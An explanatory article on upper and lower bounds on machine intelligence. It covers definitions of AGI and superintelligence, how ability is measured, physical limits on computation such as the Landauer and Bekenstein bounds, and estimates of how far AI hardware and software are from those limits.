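# Upper and Lower Bounds on Machine Intelligence

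## What a limit on machine intelligence means

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do work that takes thinking when people do it, such as proving theorems, planning a project or designing other machines. The modern question of how far that ability could go starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

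Good's argument leaves open where the process would end. It might continue until the laws of nature prevent further improvement, or it might stop slightly above the human level. Answers take the form of bounds. An upper bound, or ceiling, is a level of ability that no machine, or no machine with given resources, can exceed, though machines may never get near it. A lower bound, or floor, is a level that machines could at least reach if certain premises hold. The main premise is usually that people can build a machine about as capable as a person, and anyone who rejects the premises can reject the floor too.

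### Absolute limits and limits per unit of resource

Some limits on performance apply to every possible machine. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives tic-tac-toe as the plainest case. The game has strategies that never lose, and no machine, however large or fast, can play better than they do. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to search every line to the end of the game and pick the move with the best guaranteed outcome. No realistic computer could finish that search, so a real chess program has a second, lower limit that depends on its hardware. More computing power brings this lower limit closer to the absolute one, but never all the way.

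Physics mostly limits computation per joule of energy, per kilogram of hardware or per second, so the limit on total computation depends on how much energy, hardware and time are available. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even with the best possible algorithms and hardware, machines in our solar system would have the energy output of only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and that expanding further would be slow. If a machine with a galaxy's energy could be more intelligent than one with a star's, the practical limit on machine intelligence would keep rising for a very long time.

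Extra hardware does not always save time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that it cannot speed up experiments on living organisms or whole economies unless someone can simulate them accurately enough.

### AGI, ASI and three ways to be superintelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. It could, for example, keep a shop's accounts, learn an unfamiliar card game and plan a house move about as well as an ordinary adult. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. It would, for example, be better than an entire drug company at finding drugs and better than an entire engineering firm at designing bridges.

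Both definitions follow Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They deliberately set a high bar for ASI, which they imagine outperforming tens of thousands of experts who have ten years to work on one problem. This definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. The gap between AGI and ASI is wide, and a machine that matched human experts in every field without beating them would fall within it. The first AGI may also have uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect it to be superhuman at many things from the start, because existing models already outperform people at many tasks.

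The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a looser standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a superintelligence is any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He divided superintelligence into three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of a person sped up tenfold, who would look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time.

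A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing group. Companies and academic fields are weaker versions that already exist. A research field with a billion able members would qualify if they could organise themselves well enough to benefit from their numbers.

A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans do, not only faster or in greater numbers. No example exists above the human level, so writers usually use examples from below it. As Hutter remarks, humans are more intelligent than dogs, but not because they think faster.

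A machine can have one of these advantages without the others. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to make AI safer by restricting its hardware, but they accept that a machine running at human speed could still be a quality superintelligence. Limiting a machine's computing speed therefore does not necessarily limit its intelligence.

### From a finite resource to a finite ability

Arguments for an upper bound typically take two steps. The first establishes that some resource, such as energy or computing power, is finite. The second connects ability to that resource. If f(C) is the best ability that an amount C of the resource allows, M is the most that any machine could have, and f never falls as C grows, then no machine's ability can exceed f(M).

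Physicists can sometimes defend the first step precisely. The second is usually weaker, because nobody knows f. Suppose M is a million times what present machines use. If ability grows in proportion to the resource, the ceiling is a million times present ability. If ability rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in the resource, the ceiling is only six units above present ability. If f flattens early, the ceiling is close to present ability and barely depends on M.

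Forecasts of AI progress have the same gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Each year, hardware performance, spending on hardware and algorithmic efficiency grow by factors of about 1.5, 2.5 and 3. Together these multiply to a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. They are much less sure how this growth affects ability. Their estimates range from linear to exponential improvement, and possibly faster if AI speeds up AI research.

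Some evidence about f comes from scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the performance of models of different sizes. They have predicted the effect of extra computing well over limited ranges, though simple versions sometimes fail. There is also a general argument that f should keep rising, because learning and planning both look like forms of search, and more computing allows more search. But Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. The breakthroughs came from searching with rules of thumb that discard most of the possibilities. So f depends on the algorithm as well as the machine, and a ceiling computed for one algorithm may not apply to the next.

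It isn't obvious that more speed should count as more intelligence. Hutter considers two programs that give identical answers at different speeds, and is reluctant to call the faster one more intelligent. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) stipulates that speed alone does not count. Chalmers also thinks human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. That seems right about processing, but concluding that intelligence has just as much room above the human level requires the second step again.

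A lower bound based on many copies of a human-level mind depends on how the number of minds affects what they achieve together, but Hutter sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome.

### The measurement problem

Describing ability as rising by units or by multiples assumes a scale, and the choice of scale matters a lot. Ord uses chess to illustrate this. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which come from a simple model. The model assigns each player a positive number called a strength, so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength.

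Imagine a chess program that gains 400 points with each new version:

| Version | Elo rating | Strength relative to version 1 | Expected score against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 3 | 2,800 | 100 | 99% |
| 4 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

For the same programs, the rating rises in a straight line, the strength grows exponentially, and the expected score levels off just below 100%. Ord criticizes papers that call progress in computer chess merely linear, because the same record is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Measures of general AI ability have the same problem, and there may be no fact about which scale is the natural one.

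Unlike the strength column, the last column has a maximum, since a percentage cannot exceed 100 whatever it measures. An engineer can grade a machine by the share of tasks it gets right or by the average time between its failures. A machine that stops making mistakes reaches 100% on the first scale and infinity on the second, so the infinity comes from the choice of scale. Ord applies this to the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation group METR, which grades AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test. Another system could still solve much harder problems, or solve the same ones with far less computing.

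Hutter shows that whether a measure of intelligence has an upper limit can depend on the scale. Suppose I is a player's skill at chess, with perfect play at 1. If every score is converted to 1/(1−I), a player at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and perfect play is at infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more sensible because a gain of 0.001 near the top looks tiny on it. Yet he allows that among near-perfect competitors a tiny edge might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race. The Legg-Hutter score, which averages performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler ones more weight, also runs from zero to one, so it has an upper limit by construction.

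Some changes of scale are less drastic. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, but a quantity that rises without limit still does so afterwards. Whether ability has a maximum therefore depends somewhat less on the choice of scale than whether progress is speeding up. The answer must still come from the tasks themselves, for example from whether perfect play is possible, because a score may stop at one only because of the scale chosen.

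Loose claims about multiples of intelligence are harder to defend. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects to forecasts of machines "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence matches going from 2 to 4 in relative growth, but going from 2 to 3 in absolute growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists, but asks what notion of it could make sense of a claim that AI became thirty-three million times more intelligent in fifty years. Chalmers avoids multiples by describing superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, though this still assumes that such distances can be compared. The definition of ASI above requires only a judgement, task by task, of whether the machine or the group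 of experts did better, so it cannot express how far above the experts a machine is.

### Where progress could level off

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which AI might stop improving:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favoured the opponent, and might find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict.
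- There may be a limit to intelligence per unit of resource, even with the best algorithms and hardware. This is where the single star comes in.
- The hardware paradigm may run out. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics permits.
- The algorithmic paradigm may run out in the same way, if even the best neural network gets much less from its computing power than some other method would.
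- Training data may lack what a system needs to learn, especially knowledge that people never put into words and the context of particular situations. A very intelligent system could then be missing whole skills.
- Progress may stall before any of these points because of some weakness in the AI that began the process.

Only the first two limits apply to machines in general. The middle three apply to machines built or trained in certain ways, and a new kind of chip, method or data source would lift them. A plateau in present systems would therefore be poor evidence of an absolute limit. The opposite mistake is probably more common. Ord notes that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational. An explosion could stop well short of those limits, and two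 explosions with different starting points might stop at different levels of intelligence.

How much a limit matters also depends on how far below it humans are. Hutter doubts that humans are already nearly as good as possible at reaching their goals, but says he cannot rule it out.

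## What physics allows a computer to do

Every computer is a physical object, so the laws of heat, energy and light limit how little heat a computation can release, how many operations a machine can perform per second, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. These limits follow from constants of nature, so they hold for any possible design.

### Erasing a bit releases heat

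In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost. Erasing one bit at absolute temperature T must release at least this much heat:

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At this limit, one joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, is enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

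Erasing a bit produces heat because it merges two possibilities into one. A memory cell holds 0 after erasure whether it held 0 or 1 before. But the laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference has to end up somewhere. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that if the difference doesn't go into another part of the memory, it goes into the unobserved motion of molecules. That raises their entropy, a measure of how many microscopic states they could be in, by at least k ln 2. Multiplying this increase by the temperature gives the heat.

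Physicists from Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern tested Landauer's limit in 2012. They used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in one of two traps, which stood for 0 and 1. They erased this one-bit memory by driving the bead into the same trap wherever it had started. The average heat they calculated per erasure came closer to kT ln 2 as they erased the bit more slowly. In 2016 another group measured about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules for a tiny magnetic bit, 44% above the limit. Some philosophers of physics still object that the usual derivations of Landauer's principle are circular, but most physicists accept it.

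The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the computer's temperature. At 3 kelvins, the temperature of the radiation that fills space, it is a hundred times lower than at room temperature. Cooling the computer further would use more energy for refrigeration than it saved in computing.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computation doesn't have to erase any. An ordinary AND gate loses information. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if both of those are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the starting state.

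Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation. The machine works out the answer while keeping a record of its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backwards until the record is gone. This undoes the record instead of erasing it, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy per operation.

Reversible computing needs more memory and runs more slowly. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reports that if an ordinary program takes n steps and m units of memory, a reversible version can run in time proportional to n with memory of the order of m × nᵃ, where the designer can make a as small as desired. For a trillion steps and a = 0.1, that is about 16 times the memory, ignoring constant factors. The loss of speed is harder to avoid, because even a reversible step releases some heat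 if it happens quickly, and the heat approaches zero only as the step becomes infinitely slow.

Any useful machine still has to erase some information. Correcting an error turns several faulty states into one correct state, which is irreversible. A machine that observes the world keeps taking in new data, and Sandberg points out that it may not be able to undo this because the world outside changes unpredictably. A quantum computer's computing steps are reversible, but measuring the result and resetting the machine are not. A reversible computer that acts in the world would therefore still use energy to erase information, though not for every operation.

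Reversible hardware is still experimental in 2026. Lloyd had already cited working reversible circuits that released considerably less heat than conventional ones, and in 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip designed to recover part of the energy its circuits use. But the processors that train and run AI models use ordinary irreversible logic, and they release so much more heat than the Landauer limit requires that the limit doesn't yet constrain them.

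### Energy limits speed

A second limit concerns the energy a computer contains while it is working, whether or not that energy turns into heat. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time h/4E to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Here h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so the number of operations per second can be at most:

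4E/h

Physics limits a computer to about 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule of energy. The limit exists because a quantum state changes only when its components at different energies get out of step. Each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy, so with little energy they get out of step slowly.

Lloyd used this result to find the greatest possible speed of an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The most energy a kilogram can supply is mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Putting this into 4E/h gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

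Splitting a computer into many processors doesn't raise the total number of operations it can perform per second. If N logic gates share energy E equally, each has E/N and runs at 1/N the speed of a single gate with all of it. The designer can only choose between a few fast gates, which suit serial work (steps that depend on earlier ones), and many slow gates, which suit parallel work (steps that can happen at the same time).

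An older figure, Bremermann's limit, is four times lower. In the 1960s, Hans-Joachim Bremermann also started from mc², but he used the uncertainty principle to argue that handling one bit takes a time of at least h/E. The result is c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Margolus and Levitin's minimum time is h/4E, which accounts for the whole difference. Lloyd notes that critics had faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle. The later theorem allows a machine to exceed Bremermann's figure.

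*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, a 2005 paper, proposes gravitational limits that are stricter than Lloyd's by about three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation. Other work suggests that the limit could be looser. The theorem concerns how fast a physical state can change, and the physicists Stephen Jordan (2017) and Nikolai Sinitsyn (2018) described quantum schemes that in principle need arbitrarily little energy per elementary step without slowing down. The figure of 5 × 10⁵⁰ is best read as the result of applying a well-understood theorem to one natural way of counting operations.

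### Limits on memory

A system that can be in N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits, and entropy is a count of such states on a logarithmic scale. The most a computer can store is therefore its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd estimated this for the ultimate laptop by treating its entire energy as radiation trapped in a one-litre box, and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits. An exact figure would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, but the estimate isn't very sensitive to the details, since allowing ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold.

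To use all its memory, this laptop would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its contents would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvins. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require the machine to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the power output of the Sun, through the surface of a one-litre box. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

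A more modest estimate assumes that the computer's matter stays intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If most of them stored one bit each, and each bit could change 10¹⁵ times a second, the machine would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, more than ten orders of magnitude fewer than the ultimate laptop. This seems a much better guide to what engineers could ever build, though even this machine would have trouble getting data in and out.

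The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit on storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most this many bits:

2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is h divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. The bound exists because quantum uncertainty blurs states that are too similar, so a region of limited size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. The bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. Sandberg calculates that a hydrogen atom could hold at most about four million bits and a proton only 44.

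For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound allows about 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate of 2 × 10³¹. The bound is therefore loose for objects of ordinary density, and Sandberg relies on the tighter estimate in practice. A black hole reaches the bound. Compressing the ultimate laptop into a black hole would make its radius so small that its memory would fall to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, while its speed would stay the same. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* estimates that it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after some 10³² operations. Determining whether anyone could read out the result would require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't have.

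One advantage of compressing the laptop into a black hole is that the whole machine could work on a single chain of steps, because a signal would cross it in about the time a bit takes to flip. In the one-litre laptop, a signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip, so distant parts have to work independently for long stretches.

### The speed of light and Jupiter brains

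The same problem becomes much worse in a large machine. More matter and energy allow more computation, so the obvious way to raise the limits is to build a bigger computer. Sandberg studied what would happen at the scale of a planet or beyond, where enthusiasts call such machines "Jupiter brains". No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second:

| Machine | Width | Time for a signal to cross it |
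|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 10 cm | 0.3 billionths of a second |
| "Zeus", Sandberg's planet-sized computer | 18,000 km | 0.06 seconds |
| A computer the size of Jupiter | 140,000 km | about half a second |
| "Uranos", Sandberg's swarm of computers around a star | 300 million km | about 17 minutes |

Even at the speed of light, a signal would take about half a second to cross a mind the size of Jupiter. The human brain works as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres wide before signal delays began to slow it down. A Jupiter-sized mind would be nearly five times that width, so if each of its thoughts needed contributions from every region, it would have to think more slowly than a person.

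Faster minds have to be smaller. By the same arithmetic, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human could be only 30 kilometres wide, and one that thinks a million times faster could be only 30 metres wide. A speed superintelligence could be larger only if most of its thinking happened locally.

The other way to deal with the delay is to do most of the thinking locally, and Sandberg takes the human brain as a model. The brain as a whole is slow, but people react quickly because fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement by themselves. Slower high-level systems step in only when needed. Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more levels of this kind could be much larger and still act as one mind, because most of its work wouldn't have to wait for the slow top level. Nobody knows whether this would work for hard intellectual problems, where an idea in one region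 may matter to every other region.

Zeus is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Sandberg estimates that a solid diamond sphere with a radius above roughly 9,800 kilometres would crush its own atomic bonds, so Zeus couldn't be much bigger. Its processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of connections, even though only one connection in a hundred is long-distance. Each processor switches in about a trillionth of a second, so it could perform about 60 billion steps in the time a signal takes to cross the sphere.

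Zeus would also depend almost entirely on reversible computing. At its working temperature of 4 kelvins, it could radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts into space, which would limit it to erasing 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. At Sandberg's upper estimate of its speed, 10⁴⁹ operations per second, it could erase only one bit for every 40 million billion operations.

Heat limits the size of less efficient machines much sooner. A solid spherical computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, and volume grows faster than surface area. If it releases one watt per cubic metre and has to stay below 1,000 kelvins, its radius can't exceed about 170 kilometres. Large external radiators or a more spread-out design would relax this limit, but spreading the machine out lengthens signal delays.

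The speed of light limits how much computation can contribute to any one quick decision, but it doesn't limit the total amount of computation, because builders can always add more machines further away. This limit has little effect on work that divides into independent pieces. A planet-sized mind that had to split into parts would resemble a collective superintelligence, and its ability would depend on how well those parts could share the work.

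### From operations to ability

All these results limit computation, and the link from computation to ability is still missing.

Code-breaking shows how weak the connection can be. Imagine a computer with the mass of the Earth that runs at Bremermann's limit and tests one encryption key per operation. It could try every possible 256-bit key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take it nearly 10⁷² years. Making the computer a thousand times more powerful would add only ten bits to the length of key it could break in a given time. A better algorithm can do much more. Quantum search needs only about the square root of the usual number of trials, so for the same number of steps it doubles the length of key that the machine can break. Doing this with hardware alone would take about 10⁷⁷ Earths. (The steps of a quantum search have to follow one another, though, so a planet-sized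 machine would be badly suited to it.)

A few researchers have tried to connect energy to intelligence directly. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence, I, as its total score on a fixed list of tasks, with harder tasks weighted more. The central assumption is that this score can't exceed a constant multiple of the number of irreversible bit operations, N, that the system performs:

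I ≤ αN

Perrier's reason is that planning involves comparing possible futures and discarding most of them, and discarding information is irreversible. Since each irreversible operation costs at least kT ln 2, the energy needed for an intelligence score of I is at least:

F × kT ln 2 × I/α

F measures how wasteful the hardware is and equals 1 for ideal hardware.

The result then depends on α, the amount of intelligence that each irreversible operation yields, but Perrier gives no value for it. If two programs solve the same problems and one erases a thousand times fewer bits, its α is a thousand times higher. The formula therefore leaves the relation between computation and ability unknown. The proportionality is also doubtful at the top of the scale, because the score on a fixed list of tasks has a maximum, and further operations add nothing once a system reaches it. Perrier acknowledges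 that it is unclear how generally the link between irreversibility and intelligence holds.

*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) examines how much faster a system, such as a trained network, can solve a class of related problems if it contains information about what they have in common. It proves that each bit of this information can at most double the system's speed, apart from a constant factor, so ten bits could make it about a thousand times faster. Storing the information takes energy, so the system has to be used a certain number of times before the energy it saves makes up for this.

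The theorem assumes that solving a problem means searching through possible programs, and that the work doubles with each extra bit of program length. Within that model, it explains why memorising old answers gives no lasting advantage on new problems. As an energy limit, it is extremely loose. Storing a thousand relevant bits at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the theorem would allow those bits to speed up the search by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. The hard part is finding the right thousand bits, and the theorem does not account for the energy needed to do that.

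*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures of efficiency in bits per joule, but does not set the amount of energy that intelligence requires. The first measure is how many bits a system learns about the structure of its environment for each joule it uses. The second is how many bits of control it gains per joule. A system that can reliably bring about any one of eight different outcomes has three bits of control, because log₂ 8 is 3.

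Takahashi and Hayashi derive a ceiling on learning of 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. They assume that the system works in repeated cycles with limited memory, so it must overwrite something old to learn something new, which takes at least the Landauer limit of energy per bit. They show that without this assumption there is no ceiling, because a system with a ready supply of blank memory could copy information into it reversibly and learn any amount using almost no energy. Preparing the blank memory takes energy, however, so a fair comparison has to include that preparation. For control, they argue that the ceiling is probably of similar size, but they don't prove it.

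Takahashi and Hayashi also compare two language models from the Pythia family, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model predicts text better, so it could compress a sample of a billion word pieces into about 450 million fewer bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, which gives about 0.1 bits per joule. The gap between this figure and the ceiling doesn't show that AI could become 10²¹ times more efficient, because the two numbers measure different things. The ceiling concerns what a system has learned about the structure of its environment, and the example uses compression as a stand-in for that. The figure also depends on the sample size, since testing the same models on ten times as much text would have given one bit per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi say that their numbers depend on such conventions and are not a universal intelligence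 score.

A learned bit can also be worthless. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) gives a toy example in which an agent needs one bit to pick the right action, and a second bit is noise. An agent that memorises the noise stores as much information and uses as much energy as one that learns the rule, but it does no better than chance. Djordjevic proposes counting only information that helps a system predict or control what matters to it. This proposal is largely untested, and it still depends on the choice of tasks, since physics alone, as Djordjevic concedes, can't settle which goals count.

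## Estimates of how far AI is from physical limits

Present hardware is many orders of magnitude below what physics allows, and AI developers can also write better software or build more machines. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the total room for progress from all three, measured in effective compute and ignoring human obstacles such as regulation. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the estimate as a rough research note.

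| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12, possibly more |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 2 |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | about 6 in total |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, with the Sun's whole output | about 14 in total |

Gains in effective compute from different sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Better software alone would increase effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, and better software and chips together by 18. Using more energy as well would bring the total to 23 with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought published these estimates in March 2025, so some of the inputs are out of date.

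### Chips

To turn the Landauer limit on erasing bits into a limit on useful arithmetic, Forethought estimates how many bits a chip must erase for each FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so eight bits disappear. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

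It estimated that the chips of early 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, below the limit.

The figure of 10¹³ was somewhat high for 2025 but is about right for 2026. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022 that does 8-bit operations about twice as fast. They also cite a trend in which the energy efficiency of such chips doubles every 2.7 years. Four years of that trend would bring 8-bit efficiency to about 8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which still leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

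Ten erasures per FLOP is harder to accept, because it is close to the logical minimum and an ordinary multiplier throws away many intermediate results. The simple 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has 16 AND gates, so an 8-bit version would have about 64, and each gate loses information. A hundred erasures per FLOP seems more realistic for a chip whose gates are all irreversible, which would reduce the room for improvement to about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could increase it again, possibly by a lot.

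The figure of two orders for chips of the present kind comes from the same study by Ho and colleagues, who worked at the research group Epoch. They calculated the energy per operation as the sum of two parts:

- **Transistors:** the energy to switch one transistor, multiplied by the number that switch per operation. They allow 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches.
- **Wires:** the energy to charge the wires between transistors, which is their capacitance (how much charge they hold per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. They allow 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and wire lengths of 12.5 to 190 nanometres per transistor.

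Drawing many random combinations of values from these ranges gave a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The size of a multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so the same energy would allow a sixteenth as many 16-bit operations, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so a remaining improvement of anywhere from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold is plausible. The limit covers only conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible logic, optical connections, analog computing, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute inside the memory, and success with any of these could raise the limit. On the 2.7-year trend, chips would have improved nearly threefold by 2026, leaving about 75-fold, and would reach the limit in the early 2040s.

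If manufacturing became nearly free, energy efficiency would limit how far the price of computing could fall. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. The electricity cost would remain, and only better efficiency or cheaper power could reduce it.

### How efficient is the brain?

The brain uses about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, several times more than current chips. The calculation above would then put the brain's efficiency nearly six orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit.

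The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the same figure of six orders of magnitude in 2021. Jacob Cannell disputed it on the forum LessWrong. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* had already compared the brain there with the best possible learning machine on energy, size, speed and other measures. Cannell argued that the brain is close to the limit for energy. A brain near the limit would leave AI less room to surpass people through better hardware.

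A reply on the same forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, challenges three steps of Cannell's argument.

One is how much energy a reliable bit needs. Cannell put it at about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times the Landauer limit, because with less energy random heat would flip the bit too often. The reply accepts that a bit may need this much energy to be stable, but points out that a machine can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Cannell answered that every conventional computer, like the brain, loses all of it as heat.

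Cannell estimated that the brain's analog method of multiplying, which adds up many small noisy signals, needs about 6,000 electronvolts to match the precision of an 8-bit multiplication. According to the reply, the minimum energy for a digital multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, and no law of physics requires a computer to use the analog method.

The last is wiring, where Cannell treated the energy a signal loses in a wire as unavoidable. But moving a bit doesn't erase it, and the reply gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy. Cannell considered optical connections too bulky for short distances on a chip and superconducting ones impractical.

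Cannell then conceded that the claim should have said "limits for conventional computation". That narrower claim is quite defensible. Ho and colleagues' range for the energy of a transistor switch, about 0.2 to 6 electronvolts, includes Cannell's figure. Their ceiling for the efficiency of conventional chips is about a hundred times the brain's efficiency if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the brain does 10¹⁷, which is also a serious estimate, it is already at that ceiling.

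Nobody can measure the brain's computation directly, but its power use gives an upper bound. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, expects this method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, or output fibre. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may be at or close to their minimum physical size. These views are compatible, since axons could be nearly as thin as possible and still waste energy compared with a completely different device.

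The brain's energy efficiency may be near the best that conventional, irreversible hardware can achieve, but it is very unlikely to be near the best that physics allows. Even if conventional hardware could do little more computation per joule than the brain, a data centre could still do far more in total, because it can use millions of times as much power.

### More chips and more energy

Forethought estimates how many chips there could be from the energy available to run them. By its figures, data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and AI accounted for 10–20% of this, so AI used roughly 0.1–0.3% of the total. That share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times. Together these would be a 300,000-fold increase, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought gives as about 5. Collecting the Sun's output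 in space would multiply this by about a billion, for a total of roughly 14 orders of magnitude.

The construction boom of 2025 and 2026 has raised AI's electricity use and so reduced the room left for growth, but not by much on this scale. If AI now used ten times as much electricity as in Forethought's figures, the estimate would fall by only one order of magnitude.

Forethought's figure for the whole Sun looks too low. The world's average electricity use is about 3.5 × 10¹² watts, so AI's share in Forethought's figures was roughly 7 × 10⁹ watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If AI received a fifth of that, its energy supply would grow by about 16 orders of magnitude, or by 15 if its present use is already ten times higher. Forethought's factor of a billion is roughly the ratio between the Sun's output and the sunlight that reaches Earth, but the previous step in Forethought's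 estimate uses only part of that sunlight.

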